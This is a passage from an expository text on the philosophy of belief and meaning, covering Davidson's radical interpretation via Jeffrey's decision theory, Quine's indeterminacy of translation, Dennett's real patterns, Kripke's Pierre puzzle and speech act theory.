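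Ramsey's method would not work here because it relies on gambles, and the interpreter can't tell that a German sentence describes a gamble until she has interpreted it. Davidson instead turned to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which attaches both probability and *desirability* to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is roughly how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true. It equals the average desirability of the different ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

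An agent considers the sentence "I bet a dollar", where the bet pays five dollars if the next card is a club and nothing otherwise. If she values only her net winnings and puts the chance of a club at 0.25, the desirability of the sentence is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.25. Jeffrey showed how to recover both probabilities and desirabilities from an agent's preferences among propositions. Davidson replaced the propositions with uninterpreted sentences.

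### Credences before meanings

A tautology, such as "S or not-S", is true whatever happens, so it is never news, and Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. It can come true in two ways, through S or through not-S. Writing *P* for the agent's credence and *D* for desirability, we therefore have:

0 = P(S) × D(S) + (1 − P(S)) × D(not-S)

Solving for the credence gives the formula that Davidson uses:

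P(S) = 1/(1 − D(S)/D(not-S))

If D(S) = 2 and D(not-S) = −3, then P(S) = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Weighted by their probabilities, the two desirabilities average to 0, since 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. If S is just as welcome but its falsity would be less bad, with D(not-S) = −1, the credence falls to 1/(1 + 2), or one third. The formula also implies that a sentence and its negation can't both be better news than a tautology, since their weighted average has to be 0. It gives no answer if the agent doesn't care whether S is true, because both desirabilities are then 0. The interpreter has to work out the agent's credence in such sentences from compounds that combine them with sentences the agent does care about.

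At this stage the interpreter may know that Kurt's credence in "Es regnet" is 0.6 without knowing that the sentence is about rain. She then looks for what in his surroundings raises and lowers his credence in each sentence, applies charity, and builds a truth theory as before. In Davidson's example, if an agent is regularly confident of "The coffee is ready" when and only when the coffee is ready, the interpreter tries out the T-sentence "'The coffee is ready' is true if and only if the coffee is ready."

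To use the formula, she must already be able to recognise negations and tautologies, so she has to identify the logical words from preferences alone. Davidson proposed searching for a connective that means "not both", which logicians call the *Sheffer stroke* and write as "|". We can define every other truth-functional connective, including "and", "or" and "not", in terms of it. "S|S" means that S and S are not both true, which is equivalent to not-S, and "S|(S|S)" is a tautology. If a connective in Kurt's language is the stroke, he will never rank S and "S|S" both above the tautology or both below it.

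This was Davidson's third attempt. Rabinowicz recounts in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that Davidson first tried "neither … nor" and then "either … or … but not both", and that the logician Stig Kanger showed him why the second would fail. Rabinowicz finds gaps in the third version too. As Davidson stated it, the test doesn't exclude "neither … nor", and even with a repair it can't exclude connectives such as "it is impossible that both". Rabinowicz thinks Davidson could answer this by treating the choice of connective as a hypothesis, which the interpreter keeps if Kurt's other preferences fit Jeffrey's theory and otherwise replaces with another.

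Rabinowicz considers another problem more serious. Jeffrey's proof that suitable credences and desirabilities exist, which builds on work by Ethan Bolker, requires that for every consistent proposition there is a stronger consistent one, and that for every set of propositions, even an infinite set, there is one exactly as strong as all of them together. No language can meet both requirements, because its sentences can in principle be listed one after another, and any collection that can be listed this way is too small. An approximate version of the method might still work for a rich enough language, but somebody would have to prove it, and Rabinowicz remarks that Davidson never took up the problem.

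### What Jeffrey's theory leaves open

Even with all of Kurt's preferences, the interpreter may not be able to settle on a single set of credences. If one assignment fits, so do others, and Rabinowicz gives the general rule. When the tautology stays at 0, the rule allows her to replace each credence *P* with *P* × (1 + *cD*) and each desirability *D* with *D*/(1 + *cD*), for a suitable constant *c*. With *c* = 0.1, the earlier example becomes:

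| | Credence in S | D(S) | D(not-S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 0.6 | 2 | −3 |
| Second assignment | 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 | 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 | −3/0.7 ≈ −4.29 |

Both assignments give every sentence the same place in Kurt's ranking. The changes in credence and desirability offset each other, as in the taxi example, where a higher credence in rain went with a lower value for a ride in the rain. The factor 1 + *cD* must stay above 0 for every sentence, so *c* = 0.1 is possible only if every sentence in Kurt's language has a desirability above −10. If his desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* would have to be 0, and his credences would be unique.

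Davidson was content with this. He expected the same kind of freedom in interpretation, where an interpreter can change the meanings she assigns if she also changes the beliefs to match. He compared this to the choice between grams and ounces.

### Can the interpreter detect the starting attitudes?

The method assumes that the interpreter can find out what Kurt holds true, or would prefer to be true, before she knows his mind. An honest assertion would show that he holds a sentence true, but she can't count his assertions as evidence until she has some reason to think he isn't lying, joking or reciting. Kripke's sincerity condition raised the same difficulty for Mara's colleague. Davidson conceded that any reason for thinking someone holds a sentence true already "assumes a lot" about that person's intentions, purposes or values.

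Davidson hoped that starting from preferences would help, since they are closer to action. But the interpreter still has to discover which of two sentences Kurt would rather have true. She might write both on cards and offer to make true whichever he picks, though he would have to understand the offer. Rabinowicz points out that Davidson doesn't discuss how an interpreter could test for these preferences, or whether any real person's preferences are orderly enough for the theory.

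Davidson answered the first point in "What Thought Requires" (2001). He argued that the theory would expose a bad test of preferences, because the interpreter's results would make no sense. This seems right for a test that gives haphazard answers, but it doesn't work for one that gets every preference backwards. Suppose Kurt pushes away the card he likes better, and the interpreter takes this as choosing it. She will record desirabilities of −2 for S and 3 for not-S. The formula depends only on their ratio, so it still gives a credence of 0.6, and the reversed preferences satisfy Jeffrey's conditions as well as the real ones did. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward function raised the same difficulty. To notice her mistake, the interpreter would have to find it incredible that Kurt wants to be cold, hungry and in pain.

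Davidson did extend the principle of charity to values, and he thought that understanding someone requires sharing many evaluations with them. An interpreter who assumes such agreement can correct the error. But she then relies on that assumption where Davidson had hoped to rely on the structure of the theory.

### Does charity hide disagreement?

A rule that favours making speakers right could lead an interpreter to overlook their mistakes. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), the philosopher Richard Grandy imagined that Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who isn't a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would credit him with a true belief about the man in the garden, but Paul far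 more plausibly has false beliefs about the man in front of him.

Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead. An interpreter should attribute to a speaker a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar to her own as possible. This lets her attribute a false belief to Paul when she would have made the same mistake in his place.

How far this differs from Davidson's own view depends on how one reads him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his interpreter puts herself in the speaker's position, and it is misleading to say that she maximises agreement. Rabinowicz attributes this empathy to Quine and finds Davidson less willing to allow for differences in belief. In a 1985 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Davidson tells the interpreter to allow for a speaker's history when she works out his needs and values, but to treat his beliefs as mostly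 true. If that was his considered view, Grandy's principle is the better guide to interpreting Paul.

Both rules allow disagreement. Kurt and his interpreter can disagree about whether it is raining because they agree about so much else, such as what rain looks like and where it comes from. Davidson thought that without such shared beliefs, two people would not be disagreeing about the same thing. Charity is most likely to mislead an interpreter who has heard little from the speaker. If Mara's colleague knows only one remark of hers, he can always interpret "safe" in a way that makes her right, and he may then miss a real disagreement about the bridge.

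### Which cause is a belief about?

Even an interpreter with perfect records of what Kurt holds true may not know what his sentences are about. Rain makes him accept "Es regnet", but so does the light that reaches his eyes from the falling drops, and so does the activity in his optic nerves. All these causes are present whenever he accepts the sentence in the ordinary way, so the interpreter needs a reason to take it to be about the rain. In their 2005 book on Davidson, Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig argue that charity isn't enough to settle the matter. In *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation*, Ludwig also separates Davidson's project of showing how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words from his project of basing meaning on behavioural evidence described in neutral terms. He concludes that the radical interpreter can't achieve her goal with the data that Davidson allows her.

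Davidson answered the question about causes with *triangulation*, which adds a second person. In his example, two people see a lion, and each hides behind a tree and sees the other hide. The lion is the nearest cause their reactions share, since their nerve signals are separate and even the light reaching their eyes is different. In the same way, Kurt and his interpreter both respond to the rain, and each can see the other do it. Triangulation also allows for error. If the light is poor and one person reacts to the lion as he normally would to a gazelle, his reaction differs from his companion's.

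Davidson described this as a necessary condition for having concepts but "certainly not" a sufficient one. It does not distinguish a lion from a large tawny animal, since both descriptions fit the same shared cause. It also does not distinguish an error from an unusual meaning. When a learner looks at a bull and says "That's a cow", she may have misapplied the word, or her word may cover both sexes. Davidson thought that her use of that one sentence could not settle which, so an interpreter has to look at related sentences, such as "That's an udder", and at what she counts as evidence for what. Learners show that they grasp the difference between error and truth when they can explain their mistakes, for instance by saying "I thought it was an oasis".

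Davidson acknowledged that triangulation works only if both people group things in similar ways. The interpreter has to assume that she and Kurt do so before she can learn much from his reactions. In replying to the worry about data, Davidson therefore partly concedes it, because the interpreter needs this assumption as well as her observations to rule out the nerves and the light.

Davidson also applied his view to machines. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with something that may be a computer or a person. Marcia Cavell, in her introduction to the collection, explains that Davidson thought the messages could show a grasp of grammar but not that the computer meant anything by its words. The judge can't see what in the world causes the computer's answers, or whether the computer has a history of dealing with the things it mentions.

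### Does interpretation show what belief is?

If the method works, it shows how someone could find out what Kurt believes, which is not obviously the same as showing what his belief consists in. In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore denied that a language must be interpretable by someone who starts with so little. Children and field linguists succeed because they start with much more, including knowledge or expectations about people and languages. If a radical interpreter couldn't interpret Kurt, it wouldn't follow that he had no beliefs.

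Davidson called his account a conceptual exercise, meant to reveal how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another. He did not claim to describe how people actually come to understand one another or learn a first language, so it is no objection that real interpreters know more than the one he imagines. Someone could still ask why the exercise should reveal anything about belief itself. One answer is that beliefs are posits. If there is nothing more to them than their role in making sense of speech and action, an account of how to assign them is also an account of what they are. A representationalist will reject that view and treat the interpreter's results as good but fallible evidence of what someone believes.

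David Lewis gave a different account in his own paper, "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined someone who knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl, including every movement he makes or would make, and asked how those facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Because Lewis started from the physical facts, he didn't need to explain how to detect what Karl holds true, and he said explicitly that he wasn't asking how anyone would find these things out in practice. He preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, choosing ones that make Karl's behaviour rational and are close to what we would believe and want if we had lived his life and had his evidence. He then assigned meanings to Karl's words that make Karl generally truthful in his own language.

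Lewis, then, starts by treating Karl's umbrella as evidence of his beliefs in the same way as his remarks about the weather. Davidson thought this order couldn't work for most human beliefs, since we generally learn exactly what someone believes only by interpreting what he says. An umbrella may show that Kurt expects rain, but it is hard to see what he could do, apart from using language, to show that he expects less rain next century than in this one.

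Lewis could reply that the complete physical facts include what Kurt would say in every situation, and that an interpreter can use them as evidence without first interpreting his words. This reply avoids the problem of detection, but only by giving the interpreter knowledge that no listener has.

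## Is there always a fact about which belief a speaker has?

Suppose an interpreter had all the knowledge Lewis imagined, including what a speaker would say in every possible situation. Quine argued that she could still write two incompatible accounts of what his words mean that both fit everything she knows, and that there would be no fact about which is right. If Quine is right, there may be no fact about exactly which belief a person expresses, even when he speaks sincerely.

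### Radical translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She can't test the guess just by waiting for him to speak. If he says one thing when he sees rabbits and another when he sees white animals, she doesn't know whether he would accept both for a white rabbit. So she asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether he assents, dissents or does neither.

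The translator must first find out how the speaker says yes and no. Suppose he usually answers "Evet" or "Yok". She repeats his own remarks back to him, and if he mostly answers "Evet", she takes that to mean yes.

These tests give her what Quine called a sentence's *stimulus meaning*. A stimulation, such as the changing pattern of light that reaches the man's eyes over a few seconds, belongs to the affirmative half if it would switch his answer from dissent to assent, and to the negative half if it would switch his answer the other way. Quine required a switch because it shows that the stimulation prompted the answer. If "Gavagai" meant that someone was away hunting giraffe, the man might assent all day, whether or not a rabbit ran past. Quine counted patterns of light rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

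The linguist can use this method to translate reports of what everyone can see and some logical words. A word for "not", for example, turns any short sentence that the man accepts into one he rejects. To translate anything else, she has to divide his sentences into words and pair them with English words. Quine called these pairings *analytical hypotheses*.

"Gavagai" shows how much freedom the translator has. It might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached parts of rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. She could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, that seems to favour whole rabbits. But if the phrase she translates as "is the same as" means "belongs to the same rabbit as", his answer fits rabbit parts equally well.

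### The argument from below

Quine thought that readers had paid too much attention to this example. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, separates two ways of arguing for indeterminacy, which he calls pressing from below and pressing from above. The argument from below is about what individual words refer to:

1. Only facts about which sentences speakers would accept, and when, could determine what their words refer to.
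2. If one assignment of references fits those facts, others fit them equally well.
3. If the physical facts leave a question about reference open, it has no answer.
4. So there is no fact about what a word refers to.

The third premise is Quine's physicalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he held that either the physical facts settle the facts about a subject or there are no such facts.

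Philosophers usually defend the second premise with a *proxy function*, a rule that gives each thing a stand-in and never gives two things the same one. Suppose a town has three bridges, North, South and West, and only South is unsafe. Let South stand in for North, West for South, and North for West. On the shifted reading, each name refers to the stand-in of the bridge it usually names, and "safe" applies to the stand-ins of safe bridges.

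| Sentence | Usual reading | Shifted reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "North Bridge is safe" | North is safe | South is the stand-in of a safe bridge | True |
| "South Bridge is safe" | South is safe | West is the stand-in of a safe bridge | False |
| "West Bridge is safe" | West is safe | North is the stand-in of a safe bridge | True |

"Some bridge is safe" is also true on both readings, and "Every bridge is safe" is false on both. "Longer than" now holds between two stand-ins when the original of the first is longer than the original of the second. If North Bridge rusts and becomes unsafe, the first sentence becomes false on both readings.

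The general recipe in *Davidson on reference* (Williams 2012) uses a proxy function *f*, which gives each thing a stand-in that nothing else shares. A name that used to refer to *n* now refers to *f*(*n*), and a predicate that used to apply to *x* now applies to *f*(*x*). A sentence that joins the two is true on the new reading if *f*(*n*) is the stand-in of something the predicate used to apply to. Only *n* has that stand-in, so the sentence is true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one. By this recipe, "Aristotle" could refer to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri.

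Williams notes that the two readings can differ when a stand-in doesn't exist. If nobody had built South Bridge, North Bridge could still be safe, but on the shifted reading the name "North Bridge" would refer to nothing. Stand-ins that exist no matter what, as many philosophers think numbers do, would avoid this problem.

### The argument from above

The argument from above is about whole sentences and theories. Quine addressed it to people who already accept its first premise:

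1. Two physical theories, A and B, can contradict each other and yet both fit every possible observation.
2. A translator can match a foreign physicist's observation reports with her own, but she can justify her translation of his theoretical sentences only by showing that it fits those matches.
3. So even if she has adopted A herself, she may be able to translate him either as believing A or as believing B.
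4. If every physical fact leaves both translations open, there is no fact about which theory he believes.

Newton's physics offers a rough example of what A and B might be. In theory A, the stars, taken together, are at absolute rest, while in theory B they and everything else are drifting through space at ten kilometres a second. No observation could distinguish the two theories, because instruments and observers would be drifting too. Suppose a foreign physicist describes the stars as "stal". One translator writes "at rest" and the other "drifting at ten kilometres a second", and each adjusts the rest of his vocabulary for motion to match.

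Quine allowed that one translation might be simpler, or that both might be so clumsy that the translator would attribute some other theory to the physicist. But he thought A and B might also work about equally well as translations. In that case, new experiments wouldn't help, since both theories predict the same results. Questioning the physicist wouldn't help either, because he would answer in his own language and each translator could fit the answers into her own scheme. A translator's choice would depend on which scheme she happened to find first.

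The scope of this argument depends on how much of our theory of the world goes beyond all possible observation. Someone who thinks only the most speculative physics does so has to accept indeterminacy only there. Quine thought even ordinary claims about physical objects go beyond all possible observation, which would include claims about bridges.

### What this means for belief

If the man who says "Gavagai" is sincere, he believes what his sentence says. On one translation, he believes that a rabbit is there, and on another, that an undetached rabbit part is there. If neither translation is uniquely right, neither report of his belief is uniquely right. On Quine's view, speakers of the same language also translate each other, so the same is true of Mara and her colleague.

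Whether these are two beliefs depends on how finely we distinguish beliefs. Someone who identifies a belief by the circumstances in which it would be true may say they are the same, because a rabbit is present whenever an undetached part of one is. Quine conceded that "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, has a unique translation up to sameness of stimulus meaning. But someone who thinks a belief about North Bridge must involve thinking of that bridge in particular will find the shifted reading of Mara's belief very different from the usual one.

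A more serious consequence of the argument above is that the foreign physicist might have a true belief on one translation and a false one on the other, since A and B can't both be true.

Quine also attacked the usual view that what people believe is a proposition, a meaning that sentences in different languages can share. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* quotes his late conclusion that "the notion of propositions as sentence meanings is untenable". He still accepted that most reports of belief are true or false, but he denied that there is always one exact meaning for a report to match.

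### Is the choice only one of notation?

Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate but thought this harmless. An interpreter may take "rabbit" to refer to rabbits or to things that stand in some relation R to rabbits. Bennett (1985) explains in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* that for Davidson this is a decision about how to use our own sentences to interpret the speaker's. Davidson compared it to choosing a temperature scale. A room can be at 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit because both figures give the same temperature.

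The comparison works well for the three bridges. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts any Celsius temperature to Fahrenheit, and the table of stand-ins converts either reading of the bridge sentences into the other. Two interpreters who use different readings will always expect Mara to say and do the same things.

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales works less well for another of his examples. A woman calls emeralds "blue". Her interpreter can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought either choice would do if the interpreter stuck to it. But only one choice makes the woman mistaken, whereas converting a correct Celsius reading to Fahrenheit never makes it incorrect. Davidson could reply that we should call her right or wrong only relative to a scheme of interpretation, but he would then have to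 give up the idea that she is simply right or simply wrong.

Williams raises a related problem for Davidson, who tried to remove the conflict between rival reference schemes by saying that each belongs to a different language. Mara would then speak two languages, one in which "North Bridge" refers to North and another in which it refers to South. Something has to explain why the name refers to North in the first language, but the facts about Mara can't, since they are the same for both languages.

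The comparison would fail entirely if no rule converted one interpretation into the other, and Quine's later account of rival theories allows for this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he almost gave up the claim that such theories contradict each other, and counted them as rivals if nobody could reduce one to the other term by term and sentence by sentence. An interpreter choosing between such rivals would be choosing more than a notation.

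Quine argued that more troubling cases of indeterminacy are possible, but he gave no example, and one is hard to find. The drifting stars don't qualify, because anyone can convert one theory into the other by adding or subtracting the drift. Quine admitted that producing two complete rival translations of a real language would mean doing all the work of translation twice. Davidson's comparison therefore deals with the clearest cases of indeterminacy that anyone has described.

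### Could anything else settle what a speaker means?

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had found only ordinary underdetermination. Theories of electrons also go beyond the evidence, but physicists don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that once we adopt a theory of nature, we take it to settle the facts about electrons, but the choice between translations still remains open.

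This reply assumes that no physical fact could decide between the translations, but a representationalist will look for one in the speaker's brain. Quine had considered this. He accepted that each genuinely distinct mental state may have its own physical mechanism, but not that every distinction we can put into words must have one. He also granted that a bilingual person may have a private way of matching sentences between the two languages, stored somewhere in her nerves. But he argued that another bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language just as she does. This shows that fluent speakers can translate differently, but not that the facts about their brains fail to settle what they believe.

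Robert Kirk argued in 1986 that the argument from above does not support the indeterminacy of translation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, matching observation sentences leaves the translation indeterminate only if those matches are the only facts about translation. Anyone who grants that has already granted the indeterminacy, so the underdetermination of physics adds no support. If Kirk is right, the case for indeterminacy depends largely on whether Quine was entitled to limit the facts in this way.

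Other critics tried to rule out the odd translations. Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), looked at how words combine. Suppose the man accepts "white gavagai" when he sees a white rabbit but not when he sees a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", the white foot should have been enough for him to accept it. A translator can save the odd reading by taking his word for "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but he uses the same word for clouds and huts, so she would need further rules for those. The ordinary translation covers all these uses with one meaning for "white". Christopher Hookway replied that a translator can always adjust an odd scheme further to keep it consistent with what the man says. Evans's objection is still a good reason to reject rabbit parts as an explanation of how the man uses his words. It doesn't count against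 the shifted bridges, because a proxy function changes every predicate by the same rule and leaves the structure of the language unchanged.

John Searle objected in 1987 that each of us knows what we mean without observing our own behaviour. When Searle says "rabbit", he means rabbit and not rabbit part. If Quine's premises imply that there is no difference, Searle would sooner reject the premises. Quine thought that people take the words of their own language at face value. Mara can truly say "By 'North Bridge' I mean North Bridge", but if all her words shift together, the sentence is also true on the shifted reading. Searle can answer that his knowledge doesn't depend on being able to state it. He and Quine therefore disagree about whether facts about meaning must be publicly observable, and the shifted readings can't settle that.

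Lewis proposed a limit on interpretation that doesn't depend on the speaker. He had once distrusted any method that claimed to settle what "gavagai" refers to, but in the 1980s he argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, which makes them better candidates for what words mean. In an example adapted from Nelson Goodman, something is *grue* if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. Everything people have said about green things so far might fit "grue" equally well, but Lewis held that "green" still means green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. The same reasoning favours "safe" over "stand-in of a safe bridge".

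Williams points out that ordinary simplicity depends on the interpreter's vocabulary, so it does not always favor the usual reading over the shifted one. If her language had a single word for being the stand-in of a safe bridge, she could state the shifted reading as briefly as the usual one. According to Williams, Lewis avoids this problem by measuring simplicity in a special language whose basic words stand for fundamental properties. But Lewis took it as a basic fact that some properties are perfectly natural, and people who doubt that there are such facts will not accept his solution.

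### Dennett's real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett used data compression to explain what makes an attribution of belief correct, and so how two attributions can be equally correct. A string of 1,000 digits that repeats "01" contains a pattern, because "write 01 five hundred times" is much shorter than the string. The pattern is still there if 20 digits are wrong, because the rule plus a list of exceptions is still shorter than the string. Attributing beliefs and desires to someone compresses her behaviour in the same way, and the attribution is correct to the extent that it lets us predict what she will do much more efficiently than we could by tracking the physics of her body.

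Two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour. Suppose they have records of 100 occasions when Mara either crossed a bridge or avoided it. One observer says that she thinks the bridges are safe but fears heights, and gets 90 right. The other says that she thinks they are unsafe but sometimes crosses to support her firm, and also gets 90 right. If they make their mistakes on different occasions, they disagree on 20 of the 100, and each is right on 10 of those. Both have found a real pattern, since guessing would get only about 50 right. Dennett thinks that if neither does better in the long run, no deeper fact makes one of them right about her beliefs.

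These observers disagree more than users of two temperature scales do, because they predict different behaviour. More evidence would usually favour one interpretation over the other. Dennett's claim applies only when both fit all the evidence equally well, and even then a representationalist would expect Mara's inner states to settle which is right. Dennett's view seems better suited to vague or half-formed opinions than to cases where someone has clearly made up her mind and is hiding it.

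### Pierre and the two names for London

Kripke's puzzle about Pierre raises doubts about belief reports without relying on a strange translation. In France, Pierre had only heard that "Londres" was beautiful, and he still accepts "Londres est jolie". He later learned English from his neighbours in an ugly part of London, without using a dictionary, and he accepts "London is not pretty" and rejects "London is pretty". He does not know that the two names refer to the same city.

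Kripke's principles lead from these facts to a contradiction:

1. Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie", so by the French disquotation principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. He sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty", so he believes that London is not pretty.
4. He isn't reticent, and he is not disposed to assent to "London is pretty". By the stronger disquotation principle, he does not believe that London is pretty.

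Steps 2 and 3 together give Pierre contradictory beliefs. This is odd, because he may be an excellent logician, and logic alone would not show him his mistake. Steps 2 and 4 together are worse, because they make our own description of him contradictory.

The simplest way to avoid that contradiction is to give up the stronger disquotation principle, which step 4 relies on. A person could then believe that London is pretty while rejecting one sentence that says so. But Pierre would still have contradictory beliefs, and a hearer could no longer infer from a frank speaker's refusal to assent that she lacks the belief.

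Others would reject the translation in step 2, perhaps because Pierre associates "Londres" with a famous city he has read about and "London" with the place where he lives. On this view, in the tradition of Gottlob Frege, his two sentences express different thoughts. But this view makes many ordinary reports of what foreigners believe doubtful. Kripke also argued that Pierre might associate the same description with both names, and he gave a version of the puzzle that needs no second language. Peter hears of a musician called Paderewski and later of a politician called Paderewski, and doesn't realise they are the same man. He assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the musician and denies it when thinking of the politician.

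A third proposal attributes both beliefs to Pierre and explains why he isn't irrational. Nathan Salmon holds that people believe propositions under *guises*, or ways of taking them. Pierre accepts that London is pretty under a French guise and rejects the same proposition under an English one. He fails to see the conflict because he doesn't recognise that the proposition is the same. This fits the facts well, but a plain yes to "Does Pierre believe that London is pretty?" is a poor guide to what he will say or do, because it leaves out the guise.

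Kripke did not endorse a solution. He thought that cases like Pierre's strain our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs so much that it may break down. A representationalist could say that Pierre has two inner states about one city, one linked to "Londres" and the other to "London", and that there is a fact about each. An interpretationist could say much the same about two patterns in his behaviour. Neither needs more evidence about Pierre, because we already know from the story what he would say in both languages and why. We can also predict that he might save up for a holiday in "Londres" while looking for a way to leave London. Someone who knew only that he believes London is pretty would wrongly expect him to enjoy walking home through it.

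## What does a speaker do by stating a belief?

In Kripke's story, Pierre says what he thinks in both languages, and a hearer has no reason to doubt him. Most hearers lack that assurance, so they have to work out what a speaker was doing when she made a remark before they can treat it as evidence of a belief.

J. L. Austin took up this problem in lectures published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), which founded the theory of *speech acts*: asserting, promising, guessing, joking and the other things people do in saying something. Suppose a nervous driver stops at the bridge and Mara tells him "The bridge is safe." Austin would say that she may have performed three acts:

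- The *locutionary act* is saying these words with their usual meaning.
- The *illocutionary act* is what she does in saying them, such as asserting that the bridge is safe.
- The *perlocutionary act* is what she brings about by saying them, such as convincing the driver.

If a woman tells a driver that a bridge is safe and he doesn't believe her, she has failed to convince him, but she has still asserted that it is safe. Austin noticed that people can perform an illocutionary act, such as asserting or warning, by naming it. "I warn you that the ice is thin" is a warning, but nobody can alarm a skater just by saying "I alarm you." He also thought an illocutionary act requires the hearer to notice and understand it. This seems right for warnings but doubtful for assertions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Bill says that the station is closed without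 realising that Lisa has left the room. He hasn't told Lisa anything, but he has arguably asserted that the station is closed.

The words alone don't determine which illocutionary act a speaker performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Someone who says "It's raining" to test a microphone in a windowless room isn't asserting anything, even if it is raining.

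### The belief a liar expresses

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle listed the conditions for a fully successful assertion that p:

- Propositional content: p may be any proposition.
- Preparatory: the speaker has evidence for p, and it isn't obvious to both people that the hearer already knows it.
- Sincerity: the speaker believes p.
- Essential: the utterance counts as an undertaking that p represents how things are.

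A liar fails the sincerity condition but still makes an assertion. Austin distinguished *misfires*, in which the act isn't performed, from *abuses*, in which it is performed but flawed. If a passer-by declares a ship named, the act misfires because he has no authority to name it. Someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to has abused the practice of promising, but she has still promised. Lying is an abuse of assertion in the same way.

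Searle held that a speech act with a sincerity condition expresses the corresponding mental state, whether or not the speaker has it. If Mara thinks the bridge may fall but says "The bridge is safe", she therefore expresses a belief she doesn't have. A hearer can be certain which belief she expressed and still be wrong about whether she holds it.

Expressing a belief is harder to define if a person can do it without having the belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish proposed in 1979 that the speaker intends the hearer to take her utterance as a reason to think she has the belief. This covers ordinary liars, but a suspect who repeats his alibi to a detective may have no hope of being believed and no intention of giving the detective a reason to think he believes it. Max Black and Davidson suggested instead that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. That covers the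 suspect, but actors also represent themselves as believing things, without intending the audience to conclude that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the relevant sense of "represent" is not easy to specify.

### The uses of "I believe"

J. O. Urmson argued in "Parenthetical Verbs" (1952) that a speaker who adds "I believe" to a claim is often telling her hearer how far to rely on it, rather than describing her own mind. Verbs such as "believe" and "suppose" can go in the middle or at the end of a sentence, as in "The bridge, I believe, is safe." Someone who says this is making a claim about the bridge.

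The same words have several other uses:

- Mara may be reporting on herself. She tells a therapist, "I believe the bridge is safe, but my hands sweat whenever I cross it."
- She may be hedging. She tells the driver, "I believe it's safe, but check the sign."
- She may be avowing a belief. After a similar bridge collapses, a friend asks where she stands. She goes over the evidence and says, "I believe ours is safe." She answers by making up her mind about the bridge, whereas in the therapist's office she was describing herself.
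- She may be professing loyalty. At the firm's annual dinner she says, "I believe we build the safest bridges in the world."
- She may be negotiating. When the firm sells its share of the tolls, she tells the buyer, "I believe it's worth ten million."

One way to tell these uses apart is by which replies make sense. The driver can answer a hedged claim with "No, it isn't", which disputes that the bridge is safe. The therapist might say "I'm not sure you do", which disputes Mara's account of herself. The buyer can reply "I believe it's worth six" without accusing her of a mistake, since both are naming prices. He learns roughly what she hopes to get, but very little about what she thinks the share is worth. At the dinner, Mara may well believe what she says, but her colleagues would expect her to say it even if she didn't.

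### One sentence from four speakers

Suppose that an engineer, a tourist, a witness and an actor each say "I think the bridge is safe."

When an engineer states a belief about a bridge in a signed report, her readers may infer that she has examined the bridge, or relied on someone who has, and that she is prepared to defend her judgement. Because she could lose her licence for signing without grounds, her statement is evidence about the bridge as well as about what she believes. It would be weaker evidence about both if her firm had told her what to conclude.

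A tourist who tells another tourist that a bridge is safe has probably only looked at it, so his remark is poor evidence that the bridge will hold. But he has no obvious reason to lie, so his companion can fairly conclude that he is inclined to think it safe. She may learn more about his belief than a reader learns about an engineer's belief from a report written under pressure.

A lawyer asks a witness for her opinion of a bridge, and she answers under oath that it is safe. Because the question was about her opinion, her answer is false if she thinks the bridge is dangerous, even if the bridge is in fact safe. The penalty for perjury gives the jury some reason to believe her. They should give that reason less weight if she built the bridge and could go to prison if it proves unsafe.

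When an actor states a belief on stage, the audience can infer nothing about the actor's own opinion, because he would have spoken the line whatever he thought. They may infer that his character holds the belief, unless the plot has shown that the character is trying to deceive someone.

### What a speaker implies

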